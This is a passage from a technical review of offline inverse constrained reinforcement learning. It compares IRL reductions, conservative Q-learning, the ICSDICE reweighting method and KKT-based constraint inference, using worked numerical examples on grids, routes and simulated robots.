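At the innermost level, the policy maximises the reward minus a penalty $\lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of cost. The learner chooses $\lambda$ and the cost $c$, from some class of functions $\mathcal F$, so that the expert does as well as possible relative to that policy on the penalised reward. The expert's total cost serves as the budget, so none has to be specified. The three levels (policy, multiplier and cost) depend on each other, which makes the problem slow to solve and hard to tune.

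Recall the two routes from the first section, one earning 10 through $s^c$ and the other earning 9 without it. A cost of 1 with $\lambda=2$ takes 2 off the better route, and so does a cost of 4 with $\lambda=0.5$. Only the product $\lambda c$ affects the policy. Suppose that $\mathcal F$ contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members (the paper's term is a convex cone). Then $c'=\lambda c$ is itself a candidate cost, and any value that the three-level problem reaches with the pair $(\lambda,c)$, a two-level problem reaches with $c'$ alone. The reverse also holds, since the three-level problem can always set $\lambda=1$. The two maxima merge:

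$$\max_{c'\in\mathcal F}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-c')-J(\pi,\,r-c')\big].$$

This is ordinary IRL with a learned reward of $r-c'$, so the correction is $\Delta r=-c'$.

The condition on $\mathcal F$ rules out the kind of network that Anwar and colleagues used, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Unless a multiplier scales it up, a cost of at most 1 can only bring the better route down to 9, the same as the safe one. Without the multiplier, the network's output can't be capped at 1.

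The two-level problem also doesn't determine the size of the penalty. The problem's value can't exceed zero, because the policy can always copy the expert, and every penalty of 1 or more on $s^c$ reaches zero. A noise model favours larger penalties. Under the maximum-entropy model, a penalty of 1.5 leaves the agent on the forbidden route 38% of the time, and reducing that to 1% takes a penalty of about 5.6. But the gains from a larger penalty shrink quickly, so the data provide little evidence for choosing between 6 and 60, a choice that matters when the reward changes.

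### What the experiments covered

Hugessen and colleagues tested the two-level version on five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. Most of the hidden rules limited the robot's position along one axis. The main baseline was MECL, the benchmark's implementation of the method by Anwar and colleagues, which keeps the multiplier. The two measures were the share of episodes with at least one violation and the "feasible reward", which is the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

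The basic version, IRL-Base, clipped the learned cost to between 0 and 20. It had a lower violation rate than MECL, significantly so on three of four summary statistics. Its feasible reward was usually higher, but the difference was not always significant. An improved version, IRL-Plus, beat MECL on all four statistics for feasible reward and on three of four for violations. Most of the improvement came from replacing the clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's state-action pairs, which should be zero if the expert breaks no rules. IRL-Plus also used separate value networks for reward and cost and periodically reset a network's last layer. These two changes helped slightly together, but not individually.

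Hugessen and colleagues also tested the methods on HalfCheetah with expert data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained violations. IRL-Plus and MECL both kept violations near zero. IRL-Plus earned more feasible reward in each case, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

These results support the claim that the multiplier is unnecessary, but they don't isolate its effect, because IRL-Plus trained its policies with SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses past experience, while MECL used PPO. When the researchers rebuilt the multiplier method with SAC, it performed poorly at all six learning-rate settings they tried. They conclude that IRL can be competitive, but don't claim it is strictly better. Results also varied a lot between random seeds, and on two of the five robots the confidence intervals overlapped with MECL's on both measures.

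Every run took millions of steps in the simulator, and the paper proposes offline inference only as future work. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still listed the method among those that rely on interaction. The reduction lets an offline learner use an existing IRL method, but that method must itself work offline.

One such method, RGM, predates the reduction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mind the Gap* as an offline two-level algorithm for repairing badly designed rewards. The upper level learns a reward correction that makes the policy's visits match the expert's, and the lower level solves a pessimistic reinforcement learning problem with the corrected reward. The correction can add to the reward as well as subtract from it, so it is not necessarily a cost.

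### Conservative Q-learning as the offline engine

Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward under which the expert's logged actions are most probable. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to fixed logs. The method, mentioned in the first section, fits a transition model to the log and finds a cautious policy inside that model. It then adjusts the reward to make the expert's logged actions more probable, finds a new policy for that reward, and repeats.

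*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) reports a guarantee that the error in the reward shrinks as the log grows, down to a floor set by the error in the transition model. The guarantee assumes a linear structure that neural networks don't have. The method also has to learn the transitions, which is hard when states have many dimensions, and solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time it adjusts the reward.

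*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) removes both the transition model and the separate policy. It keeps a value function $Q$ and a reward network $r_\theta$, and assumes that the expert chooses actions with probability $\pi_Q(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$. The algorithm alternates between two steps.

The first step fits $Q$ to the current reward by conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the usual error in the Bellman backup:

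$$\mathcal L_Q=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-r_\theta(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the logged data, and $V(s')=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}$ is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Park computes $V$ from a periodically updated copy of $Q$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

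The penalty mainly lowers overestimates for unlogged actions, which are the errors that cause trouble offline. In the earlier example, the logged action was worth 5, and the network estimated values of 3 and 8 for two unlogged actions that were also worth 5. The penalty term is $\log(e^5+e^3+e^8)-5\approx3.05$. Its gradient pushes the 8 down about 150 times as hard as the 3, and pushes the logged action's value up. Once the 8 has fallen to 5, the term is only 0.76.

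The second step updates the reward. Park first considers raising the expert's likelihood directly, but with $Q$ held fixed that likelihood doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. Instead, the algorithm fits the reward to whatever would make the current $Q$ consistent:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[\big(r_\theta(s,a)-\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\alpha=0$, these two steps would learn nothing from the expert, because the first fits $Q$ to the reward, the second fits the reward back to $Q$, and any reward would satisfy both. The imitation comes from the CQL penalty. The expression inside its brackets equals $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, so reducing it makes the logged actions more probable. The method therefore imitates everyone whose behaviour was logged, including non-experts if the log is mixed.

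This is a serious problem for constraint inference, which depends on the difference between experts and everyone else. Park's formula for the reward step averages over the whole log, and with that formula neither step uses the expert labels. The algorithm listing in the same paper draws only expert transitions for the reward step. This uses the labels, but the network then has to extrapolate the reward to all other state-action pairs, including those that experts avoid.

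Park proves that the method converges to a single solution if the two steps together always bring different starting rewards closer to each other. But the proof assumes that the reward step maximises the expert's likelihood, while the algorithm runs the regression above, so the proof doesn't establish that the algorithm converges.

The experiments used four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), with 1 or 10 expert trajectories and 42 random seeds. Park compared BiCQL-ML with behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's actions, and with two imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE. The paper plots returns as learning curves and gives no table of final scores. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML came first on every robot except HalfCheetah, where ValueDICE was slightly ahead. With ten, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the others on all four.

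Park learned the reward offline but scored it by training a new policy on it with SAC in the simulator. The comparison also leaves out the most closely related methods, such as that of Zeng and colleagues. The behavioural cloning baseline may have been weak. It failed on every robot when given one trajectory, whereas Kang cites work that attributes ValueDICE's advantage over well-built cloning entirely to network design and regularisation. No experiment involved a hidden constraint.

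Kang calls conservatism "orthogonal to the underlying estimator" and argues that one could add it to any of the IRL methods in the lecture note. If so, a designer can choose the estimator based on what it identifies and the penalty based on how well the log covers the problem. In principle, one could add a CQL penalty to the two-level method of Hugessen and colleagues. BiCQL-ML doesn't allow this separation, because $\alpha$ controls both caution and imitation, so lowering it to reduce caution also weakens the fit to the expert.

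### Making the output a constraint

To infer a constraint, the algorithm would first need a separate term for the experts. IQ-Learn, another method that Kang reviews, has such a term. It trains $Q$ directly to make the expert's actions probable, then computes the reward from $Q$ with the same rearrangement, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. A CQL penalty over the whole log could then keep the value estimates conservative.

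The known task reward also has to enter. The cost is the part of it that the corrected reward takes away, so the cost network $c_\theta$ should fit the target

$$r(s,a)-\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big].$$

If an action earns 2, has $Q=4$ and leads to a state with $\gamma V(s')=5$, its corrected reward is $4-5=-1$ and its cost is $2-(-1)=3$. The fit should include non-expert transitions, since experts avoid the forbidden transitions, and should keep the cost near zero on expert transitions. The cost must also be non-negative, and it's better to build this constraint into the network's output than to clip the targets, because the targets vary with the next state when outcomes are random. For a harmless action, targets of $+1$ and $-1$ correctly average to zero, but clipping the negative target to zero before averaging gives a cost of 0.5.

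Even with unlimited data, the correction would not be unique. Kang restates a result from econometrics: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding

$$\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. A term like this can charge the agent for entering a state and refund the charge on leaving. Someone who reads the charge as a cost will infer a rule that doesn't exist. Non-negative costs that are zero on expert data exclude many such terms, but a cost can still move from one step of an avoided route to another.

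Econometricians remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, whose reward they know in every state, such as replacing the engine in a classic model of bus maintenance. The equivalent for constraints would be an action known to carry no penalty in any state, perhaps stopping a warehouse robot. The theorem requires the expert to sometimes take the anchor action in every state, and it recovers rewards by comparing how often the expert takes each action. If the expert never takes an action, the comparison shows only that its penalty is large.

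### When the reward or the environment changes

To evaluate the simplification, Yue and colleagues first compared how many samples each approach needs to estimate its full set of feasible answers to a given accuracy. Their upper bound for reward corrections grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, while the bound for costs, from the 2024 paper by Yue, Li and Liu, grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^6$. Ignoring other constants, the cost bound is 100 times as large when $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 times as large when $\gamma=0.99$. The difference arises because a method that learns costs must also estimate each action's reward advantage to identify which actions the expert gave up.

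These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that learning costs requires more data. Both bounds also assume the learner can sample any state-action pair, which an offline learner can't do. In grid experiments, the correction did converge faster.

The drawback appears when the learner applies its result to a new task. Yue and colleagues give an example on a 2 by 5 grid with $\gamma=0.7$, where the goal is worth 10 and the direct route to it crosses a forbidden cell. A correction of $-3$ on that cell is enough to make the agent go around it, as the expert does. Just before the forbidden cell, going straight is worth $-3+0.7\times7=1.9$, and turning aside is worth $0.7\times3.43\approx2.40$. In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves from four cells are less reliable. Going straight is now worth 6.8 and turning aside 4.05, so the agent enters the forbidden cell.

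The unreliable moves aren't needed for the failure. If only the value of the goal changes, the calculation gives:

| Value of goal | Straight on, with correction of −3 | Turning aside | Agent's choice | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 2.40 | Turns aside | 2.50 |
| 15 | 4.35 | 3.60 | Enters forbidden cell | 3.75 |
| 20 | 6.80 | 4.80 | Enters forbidden cell | 5.00 |

The choice flips when the goal is worth about 12, an increase of only 20%.

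The general condition compares the values $Q$ and $Q'$ of actions under the corrected reward in the old and new environments. Let $a_C$ be the forbidden action. The correction fails if, in some state, every other action $a$ satisfies

$$\big[Q'(s,a_C)-Q(s,a_C)\big]-\big[Q'(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big]\;>\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_C).$$

The right side is the margin by which the old correction made the forbidden action worse. The left side is how much more the forbidden action gains from the move, whether from new rewards, new transitions or a new policy afterwards.

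For hard constraints, which have no margin to overcome, Yue and colleagues prove that any feasible cost, if estimated accurately enough, keeps the agent out of every state-action pair that breaks the rule in both environments, provided that a single deviation to that pair would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both. The learned cost may therefore still permit a forbidden action that offered no extra reward in the old environment, like route D in the previous section.

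Their experiments agree with the theory. On four 7-by-7 grids, the researchers raised the goal's value from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the randomness of the moves. The transferred corrections produced policies that violated the constraints, while the transferred costs produced safe policies that earned about as much as the expert. On a HalfCheetah with rewards 10% higher and some noise in its observations, the correction again failed to prevent violations, while the cost transferred better. The researchers call this test offline, but only in the sense that the expert data was fixed. Each test used three random seeds, and the HalfCheetah correction came from IRL-Base rather than the stronger IRL-Plus.

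Hugessen and colleagues can answer this objection because they never intended the correction to stay fixed. They recommend reusing the learned function as the cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier for it. On the small grid with a goal worth 20, a multiplier just over 1.67 makes the cost of 3 a large enough penalty. The objection therefore applies to reusing the correction as part of the reward, and IRL can still be a reasonable way to learn the cost.

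A leftover cost of 0.01 on a harmless cell makes almost no difference as a penalty, but once converted to a constraint with a budget of zero, it bans the cell. Small negative costs are also dangerous because an agent could use them to offset a real violation. The learner should therefore treat all costs below a positive threshold, including negative ones, as zero. Held-out expert trajectories provide a check on this threshold, since nearly all of their costs should fall below it.

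Some methods produce a policy without a separate cost. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), for example, combines reward and safety in a single value function, so a new task reward would require new training. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, learns partly from online interaction and discourages assigning actions in unfamiliar states a higher value than the nearest demonstrated behaviour.

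With a soft constraint, even a separate cost no longer guarantees safety. In one of the grids, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's value from 1 to 2 in steps. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the learned cost stayed safe throughout. But a change in the transitions can make the learned cost unsafe too. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and entering a certain cell truly costs 1, ignoring discounting. A learner that infers a cost of 0.85 will still forbid the route through that cell, as the expert does. In a new environment where that route reaches the cell only 90% of the time, the learned expected cost is 0.765, which is within budget, so the agent takes the route. The true expected cost is 0.9, which exceeds the budget.

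## Estimating higher-reward behaviour from a mixed log

Quan and colleagues presented Inverse Constrained Superior Distribution Correction Estimation (ICSDICE) at ICML in 2024. It was the first method designed specifically for offline constraint inference. ICSDICE learns a cost directly instead of correcting the reward. For evidence, it reweights the logged behaviour to estimate what an agent that earns more reward than the expert would do. Zhang and colleagues still used it as their main offline baseline in October 2026.

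### What a higher reward proves

Suppose that the constraint is hard and that the expert earns as much as anyone can without breaking it. Any policy that earns more must then break it, or the expert would not have been optimal. The survey by Liu and colleagues defines the set of superior distributions as

$$\mathfrak D=\big\{\rho^\pi:\ \mathbb E_{\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)]>\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[r(s,a)]\big\},$$

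where $\rho^E$ is the expert's occupancy distribution. Every member of $\mathfrak D$ visits at least one forbidden state-action pair. The expert never visits a forbidden pair, so this pair must lie outside the expert's support.

Conversely, if a cost is zero on everything the expert does and positive somewhere in every superior distribution, it forbids every policy that earns more than the expert. The expert is then optimal, although another policy might tie. In the four-route example from the second section, the expert takes route C for a reward of 7, and routes A and B are superior. The cost must therefore fall on b and on at least one of a1 and a2. It may or may not fall on d, which gives the same six forbidden sets as before.

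An agent can also mix routes, which makes $\mathfrak D$ infinite, but mixtures add no new requirements. A mixture can earn more than 7 only if at least one of its routes does, and it visits every cell on that route. For example, taking A half the time and D half the time earns 7.5, but the violation must come from A, so it is not evidence against d. This causes a problem later because the distributions that ICSDICE estimates are mixtures.

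Chou and colleagues had already used the same principle in 2018, but they sampled better trajectories from a known model. Using occupancy distributions instead of single logged trajectories lets ICSDICE average out lucky outcomes and join partial trips into a route that nobody completed.

### Deriving the weights

ICSDICE uses distribution correction estimation (DICE), the reweighting approach from the first section, to describe a policy that nobody ran. Importance sampling, an older way to reweight a log, multiplies the ratios between the new policy's action probabilities and the logging policy's at every step. This requires the logging policy's probabilities, which are unknown for a fleet of human drivers. DICE methods don't need those probabilities because they estimate the ratio of occupancies directly from transitions.

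Much of the early work on DICE used it to evaluate a given policy. Yang, Nachum and colleagues showed that these estimators, although derived differently, are all regularised versions of the same linear program. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, used this approach to find the best policy under a known cost. The same derivation applies to ICSDICE, with the learner's current guess, $\hat c$, in place of the known cost.

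The starting point is the penalised objective from the first section:

$$\max_{\rho\ge0}\ \mathbb E_\rho[r(s,a)]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\rho^O}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho^O(s,a)}\right)\right]$$

subject to the flow equation in every state and to $\rho(s,a)\,\hat c(s,a)=0$ for every pair. As before, $\rho^O$ is the occupancy of the log, $f$ is the convex function that defines the divergence, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

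**Bring in the flow equation.** Attach a multiplier $\nu(s)$ to the flow equation for each state, and add the equations to the objective. Then collect everything that multiplies $\rho(s,a)$:

$$e_\nu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\mid s,a}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

If we read $\nu$ as a state's value, $e_\nu$ is an advantage, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. The starting states contribute a separate term, $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[\nu(s)]$.

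**Replace the unknown distribution with weights.** The learner can't sample from $\rho$, but it can sample from the log. Writing $\rho(s,a)=w(s,a)\,\rho^O(s,a)$ turns the problem into

$$\min_\nu\ \max_{w\ge0}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb E_{\rho^O}\big[w(s,a)\,e_\nu(s,a)-\beta f(w(s,a))\big].$$

Every average now runs over logged transitions or logged starting states.

**Solve for the weights.** With $\nu$ fixed, each pair has its own small maximisation. Setting the derivative $e_\nu-\beta f'(w)$ to zero gives

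$$w(s,a)=\max\!\Big\{0,\ (f')^{-1}\big(e_\nu(s,a)/\beta\big)\Big\}.$$

If $\hat c(s,a)>0$, the constraint requires $w(s,a)=0$. Substituting these weights back in leaves a convex minimisation over $\nu$ alone. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier constrained methods, which had to train a value function, a policy and a cost multiplier together.

The formula for $w$ depends on the divergence. For the KL divergence, $f(x)=x\log x$, and the weight is $e^{\,e_\nu/\beta-1}$, which is always positive. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, and the weight is $\max\{0,\,1+e_\nu/\beta\}$, so a sufficiently poor action gets zero weight.

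The derivation assumes that $\rho^O$ is positive everywhere, because reweighting the log cannot add pairs that it doesn't contain. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* describes a similar problem in imitation learning, where existing DICE methods either make a strict coverage assumption or limit performance by penalising deviation from the dataset.

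### The weights on the four routes

Suppose that 10% of the trips in the log follow A, 10% follow B, 50% follow C and 30% follow D. If we treat the choice of route as a single decision, the flow equation only requires the shares to add up to one. With the KL divergence and $\beta=1$, each route's new share is proportional to its old share times $e^{\text{reward}}$:

| Route | Reward | Share of log | Weight | New share |
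|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | 6.1 | 61% |
| B | 9 | 10% | 2.2 | 22% |
| C | 7 | 50% | 0.30 | 15% |
| D | 5 | 30% | 0.04 | 1% |

The reweighted log has an average reward of 9.26, above the expert's 7, so the distribution is superior. If the learner closes A, the weight on A becomes zero and the other shares change to 58% for B, 39% for C and 3% for D. The average falls to 8.09, so the distribution is still superior. If the learner also closes B, the shares become 92% for C and 8% for D, and the average falls to 6.85. This is below the expert's reward, so the search can stop.

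The last distribution still differs from the expert's because it includes D. A learner that kept penalising every difference would eventually forbid d just because its own estimate wasn't quite optimal. Checking the reward against the expert's prevents this. The classifier in the first section had no such check, so it could not distinguish clumsy from forbidden behaviour.

Random outcomes can bias the weights. The advantage $e_\nu$ averages over next states, but the log usually has only one next state for each transition. Suppose an action's single-transition advantage is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and $\beta=1$. The true advantage is zero, so the KL weight should be $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. Calculating a weight for each transition separately gives 1 or 0.14, which average 0.57. The action therefore looks about 54% more common in the higher-reward behaviour than it should. The learner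 can avoid this bias by fitting $w(s,a)$ as a function of the state and action only, so that it averages over next states before computing the weight.

The learned weights can be wrong for other reasons too. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that current methods of this type don't estimate the ratio correctly, which leads to errors in estimated cost. These errors matter most when testing a constraint offline, and *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a remedy for them.

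### Turning weights into costs

In the survey's description, the learner gives a positive cost to at least one pair in the support of each superior distribution, choosing only pairs that the expert demonstrations don't cover. A simple loss that follows this rule, for costs between 0 and 1, is

$$\min_{0\le\hat c\le1}\ \kappa\,\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[\hat c]-\mathbb E_{\rho^O}[w\,\hat c]+\eta\,\mathbb E_{\rho^O}[\hat c].$$

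The first term lowers the cost of the expert's behaviour, and the second raises the cost of the higher-reward behaviour. They correspond to the expert and policy terms in the online gradient, except that a weighted average over the log replaces runs in the environment. The third term penalizes every cost the learner assigns, which encourages sparsity.

The coefficient $\kappa$ needs to be large. Suppose an agent stays at the goal after arriving and $\gamma=0.9$. The expert arrives after 6 steps, so the goal's share of its occupancy is $0.9^6\approx0.53$. A policy that takes a forbidden shortcut arrives after 4 steps, so its share is $0.9^4\approx0.66$. With $\kappa=1$ and a small $\eta$, the loss would put a cost on the goal because the shortcut gets there sooner. The survey's rule avoids this by never putting a cost on a pair that the expert uses, and a large $\kappa$ has almost the same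 effect.

For a pair that the expert never uses, the loss assigns a cost whenever $w(s,a)>\eta$. With the weights in the table, $\eta=0.1$ closes the cells of A and B and leaves d open. Without the sparsity term, any positive weight would be enough, so d's 1% share would make it forbidden. Quan and colleagues encourage sparsity to get constraints that transfer to other tasks. Here, banning d makes no difference while C is open, but it would block the agent on a task that needed D.

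Cells a1 and a2 have the same weight, so minimising the loss forbids both, even though forbidding either one would explain why the expert avoided A. The sparsity penalty applies to each cell separately, whether or not another forbidden cell already closes the route, so it doesn't produce the smallest possible constraint here.

The sparsity term can also undo what the learner has learned. Once $\hat c$ has closed A, the weight on a1 and a2 drops to zero, so nothing in the current loss keeps their costs up. The sparsity term then pulls these costs back towards zero, and A reopens. A possible remedy is for the learner to keep the old weights and average over them, since the definition of $\mathfrak D$ requires a cost in every superior distribution, including those from earlier rounds.

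Quan and colleagues discount both the learned and the observed distributions so that the estimates are unbiased. The flow equation produces a discounted distribution, in which earlier steps count for more, while a plain count of logged transitions weights every step equally. For a 100-step trajectory with $\gamma=0.99$, a plain count gives each step a share of 1%, but the discounted distribution gives the first step about 1.6% and the last about 0.6%. Comparing the two would show a difference between an agent and an exact copy of it, and the learner would tend to put costs near the start. Weighting each logged step by $\gamma^t$ removes the mismatch.

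### The procedure

Together, the weights and the rule for placing costs give a procedure that needs only the log.

1. Set $\hat c=0$ everywhere. From the expert trajectories, compute the expert's average reward and occupancy, weighting the step at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$.
2. Fit $\nu$ on the whole log by minimising the convex objective, with a weight of zero on every pair that $\hat c$ currently forbids.
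3. Compute $w$ for the logged pairs and the average reward of the reweighted log. If it doesn't exceed the expert's, go to step 6.
4. Raise $\hat c$ on pairs that have a high weight and don't appear in the expert data. Keep it near zero on expert pairs, and apply the sparsity penalty.
5. Store the weights and return to step 2.
6. Extract a policy from the transitions that $\hat c$ still permits.

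For small problems, step 6 computes the policy directly from the weights, choosing action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $w(s,a)\,\rho^O(s,a)$. For the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues follow Quan and colleagues' extraction procedure, training a value function and a policy that imitates logged actions, with more weight on those with a higher advantage. Both updates exclude transitions that are unsafe under the learned constraint.

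Leaving out single transitions is not quite equivalent to solving the constrained problem. If a car can no longer stop before a tree, every logged action in that state leads to a crash. The filter removes all the transitions out of the state, but it may keep the transition into it, which looks harmless. The remaining data then no longer train the network's value for that state, so the value is only a guess. In the exact problem, no permitted action leaves the state, so the flow equation forces the share of time spent there to be zero and gives the transitions into it zero weight. In the minimisation, this corresponds to $\nu$ falling without limit in that state, which a neural network may handle badly.

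### The original experiments

Quan and colleagues tested ICSDICE on grid worlds, a point moving through a maze, and simulated robots. On the grids, they compared it with RECOIL-V, an offline imitation method. They report that ICSDICE recovered the constraints accurately, outperformed the baselines and adapted to high-dimensional environments.

The robot benchmark has five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Zhang and colleagues, who reused its data, report that it contains 50,000 expert transitions and 200,000 suboptimal ones, and that it uses the true constraints only for evaluation. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the expert data would amount to 50 full episodes, compared with the 10 trajectories that Anwar and colleagues used for the HalfCheetah, where they also had a simulator.

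Each hidden rule is a threshold on a single quantity. The HalfCheetah and one version of the Ant must stay out of the region $x<-3$. A second version of the Ant and the Walker have speed limits, which the survey lists as 0.5 and 1. For the one-legged Hopper, the survey lists a limit of 0.3 on the leg's angular velocity. The learner has to find the relevant quantity among many (the Ant's state has 113 dimensions). But because the rules are so simple, good results on these tasks are weak evidence that the method can recover a rule with a more complicated shape, although the mazes test that to some extent.

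The data also suit the method well because four-fifths of the transitions came from policies that were free to break the constraint. The log can therefore contain the higher-reward violations the method needs, whereas a company's log of careful drivers may contain very few.

### Sensitivity to the log and the settings

 

In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that the performance of offline constraint inference is unstable and depends heavily on the hyperparameters, the choice of divergence, and the proportions of expert, constraint-violating and merely suboptimal trajectories in the log. Guiliang Liu is also an author of the ICSDICE paper, so the criticism comes partly from someone who worked on the method.

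The four routes show how this can happen. The table compares the original log with one in which higher-reward trips are rare and poor ones are common. All four rows use the same routes and rewards, with $\beta=1$. Shares are rounded and are listed in the order A, B, C, D.

| Share of log (%) | Divergence | Share after reweighting (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 50, 30 | KL | 61, 22, 15, 1 | 9.26 |
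| 10, 10, 50, 30 | $\chi^2$ | 37, 27, 36, 0 | 8.66 |
| 1, 1, 18, 80 | KL | 36, 13, 32, 19 | 7.95 |
| 1, 1, 18, 80 | $\chi^2$ | 6, 5, 46, 44 | 6.38 |

With the original log, both divergences lead to the same constraint. With the other log, the KL estimate is still better, but D now has a larger share than B. The weight on d rises from 0.04 to 0.24, so with a sparsity setting of $\eta=0.1$, the constraint now forbids d, which it previously allowed.

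The $\chi^2$ estimate fails in the opposite direction. Its average reward of 6.38 is below the expert's 7, so the procedure stops in the first round without finding any constraint. An agent trained on the result would take A. The log contains A and B, but the penalty for departing from the log keeps their shares too small. Meeting the stopping rule in step 3 therefore doesn't prove that no superior distribution exists. A smaller $\beta$ would increase the shares of A and B, but it would also make the estimate rely more on rarely logged behaviour.

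The user has to choose $\beta$, the divergence, the strength of the sparsity penalty, the cost above which a pair counts as forbidden, and how long to train the weights between constraint updates. The true constraint is unknown in a real application, so there is no obvious score for tuning these settings. Results also vary between runs with identical settings. When Zhang and colleagues later reran the method, the number of violations on one task had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

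The survey suggests using more stable techniques from offline inverse reinforcement learning, such as the method of Zeng and colleagues. These techniques could improve the estimates, but they would not supply higher-reward behaviour that the log lacks.

### Why the principle fails for soft constraints

ICSDICE infers only hard constraints, and the survey lists soft constraints as an unsolved problem for offline learning. The difficulty comes from the principle itself, because under a soft constraint a policy can earn more than the expert by visiting the expert's own state-action pairs more often.

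In the soft version of the four routes, A and B cost 1 per trip, C and D cost nothing, and the budget is 0.2. The expert takes A on 20% of trips and C on the rest, for an average reward of 7.6. A policy that takes A on half of its trips earns 8.5 and has an expected cost of 0.5, which is over budget. But it uses only cells that also appear in the expert data, so the rule cannot assign a cost to any of them.

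The learner would still find B, because always taking B earns 9 and the expert never does so. It would forbid B but allow A. An agent trained under that constraint would take A on every trip and incur five times the permitted cost.

A superior distribution does still carry information about a soft constraint. If $\rho^*$ is superior and the expert is optimal, then

$$\mathbb E_{\rho^*}[c]>\epsilon\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\rho^E}[c].$$

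This compares total costs, so it depends on how often each policy uses a pair, not only on whether it does. Suppose the learner knows the budget and knows that C and D are free. The expert takes A on 20% of trips and stays within budget, so A costs at most $0.2/0.2=1$. Any policy that mixes A and C and takes A slightly more often than the expert is superior and must exceed the budget, so A also costs at least 1, and therefore exactly 1.

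The cost of B is less certain. A mixture of B and C earns more than 7.6 only if it takes B on more than 30% of trips, so B must cost at least $0.2/0.3\approx0.67$. Any higher cost, including the true cost of 1, would explain the expert's behaviour equally well.

These inequalities require accurate frequencies. In a sample of 100 independent expert trips, the share that follow A has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A share of 16% would give A a cost of 1.25, and a share of 24% a cost of 0.83. The learner would also have to stop exempting the expert's pairs from costs, although that exemption kept the cost off the goal in the earlier example. A difference in how often two policies use a shared pair may be the only evidence of a violation under a soft constraint, though it is not evidence of one under a hard constraint.

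The same problem can arise when people intend a rule to be absolute but the environment is random. If a gust of wind pushes one expert trip in a hundred through a forbidden cell, the cell appears in the expert data, and the method will treat it as permitted.

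## Generating the missing unsafe behaviour with a learned model

When every driver in a fleet follows the rules, the log contains no higher-reward violations for ICSDICE to reweight. Zhang and colleagues designed Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) for this situation. It learns a hard constraint from expert trajectories alone, using a known reward function and a dynamics model that it fits to the same trajectories. Its evidence comes partly from places where the expert could have earned more reward but didn't, and partly from simulated alternatives to what the expert did.

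### Where the expert stops short

Suppose that a driver's reward for travelling at speed $v$ is $-(v-70)^2$, so the ideal speed is 70, but the driver always travels at 50. At 50, reward rises at a rate of 40 per unit of speed, so the driver could gain reward by accelerating. Something must be stopping the driver at exactly 50. If the driver travelled at 70 instead, the reward would already be at its maximum, and the limit could be anything from 70 upwards.

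The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions generalise this argument. In this literature the constraint function $c$ can be negative, and it forbids whatever has $c(x)>0$. If no small permitted change to $x$ would earn more reward, then, apart from some degenerate cases, there is a multiplier $\lambda$ for which all of the following hold:

- $c(x)\le0$: the expert obeys the constraint.
- $\lambda\ge0$: the constraint can hold the expert back but never push the expert forward.
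- $\lambda\,c(x)=0$: the constraint holds the expert back only at the limit itself.
- $\nabla r(x)=\lambda\,\nabla c(x)$: if a small change would earn more reward, the constraint blocks exactly that change.

The driver's unknown limit can be written as $c(v)=v-\theta$. The gradient condition gives $\lambda=40$, so $40\,(50-\theta)=0$ and $\theta=50$. For a whole trajectory, the gradient condition has an extra term for the dynamics, because a driver may also give up reward now to collect more later, such as by braking before a bend. Computing that term requires the derivatives of the dynamics.

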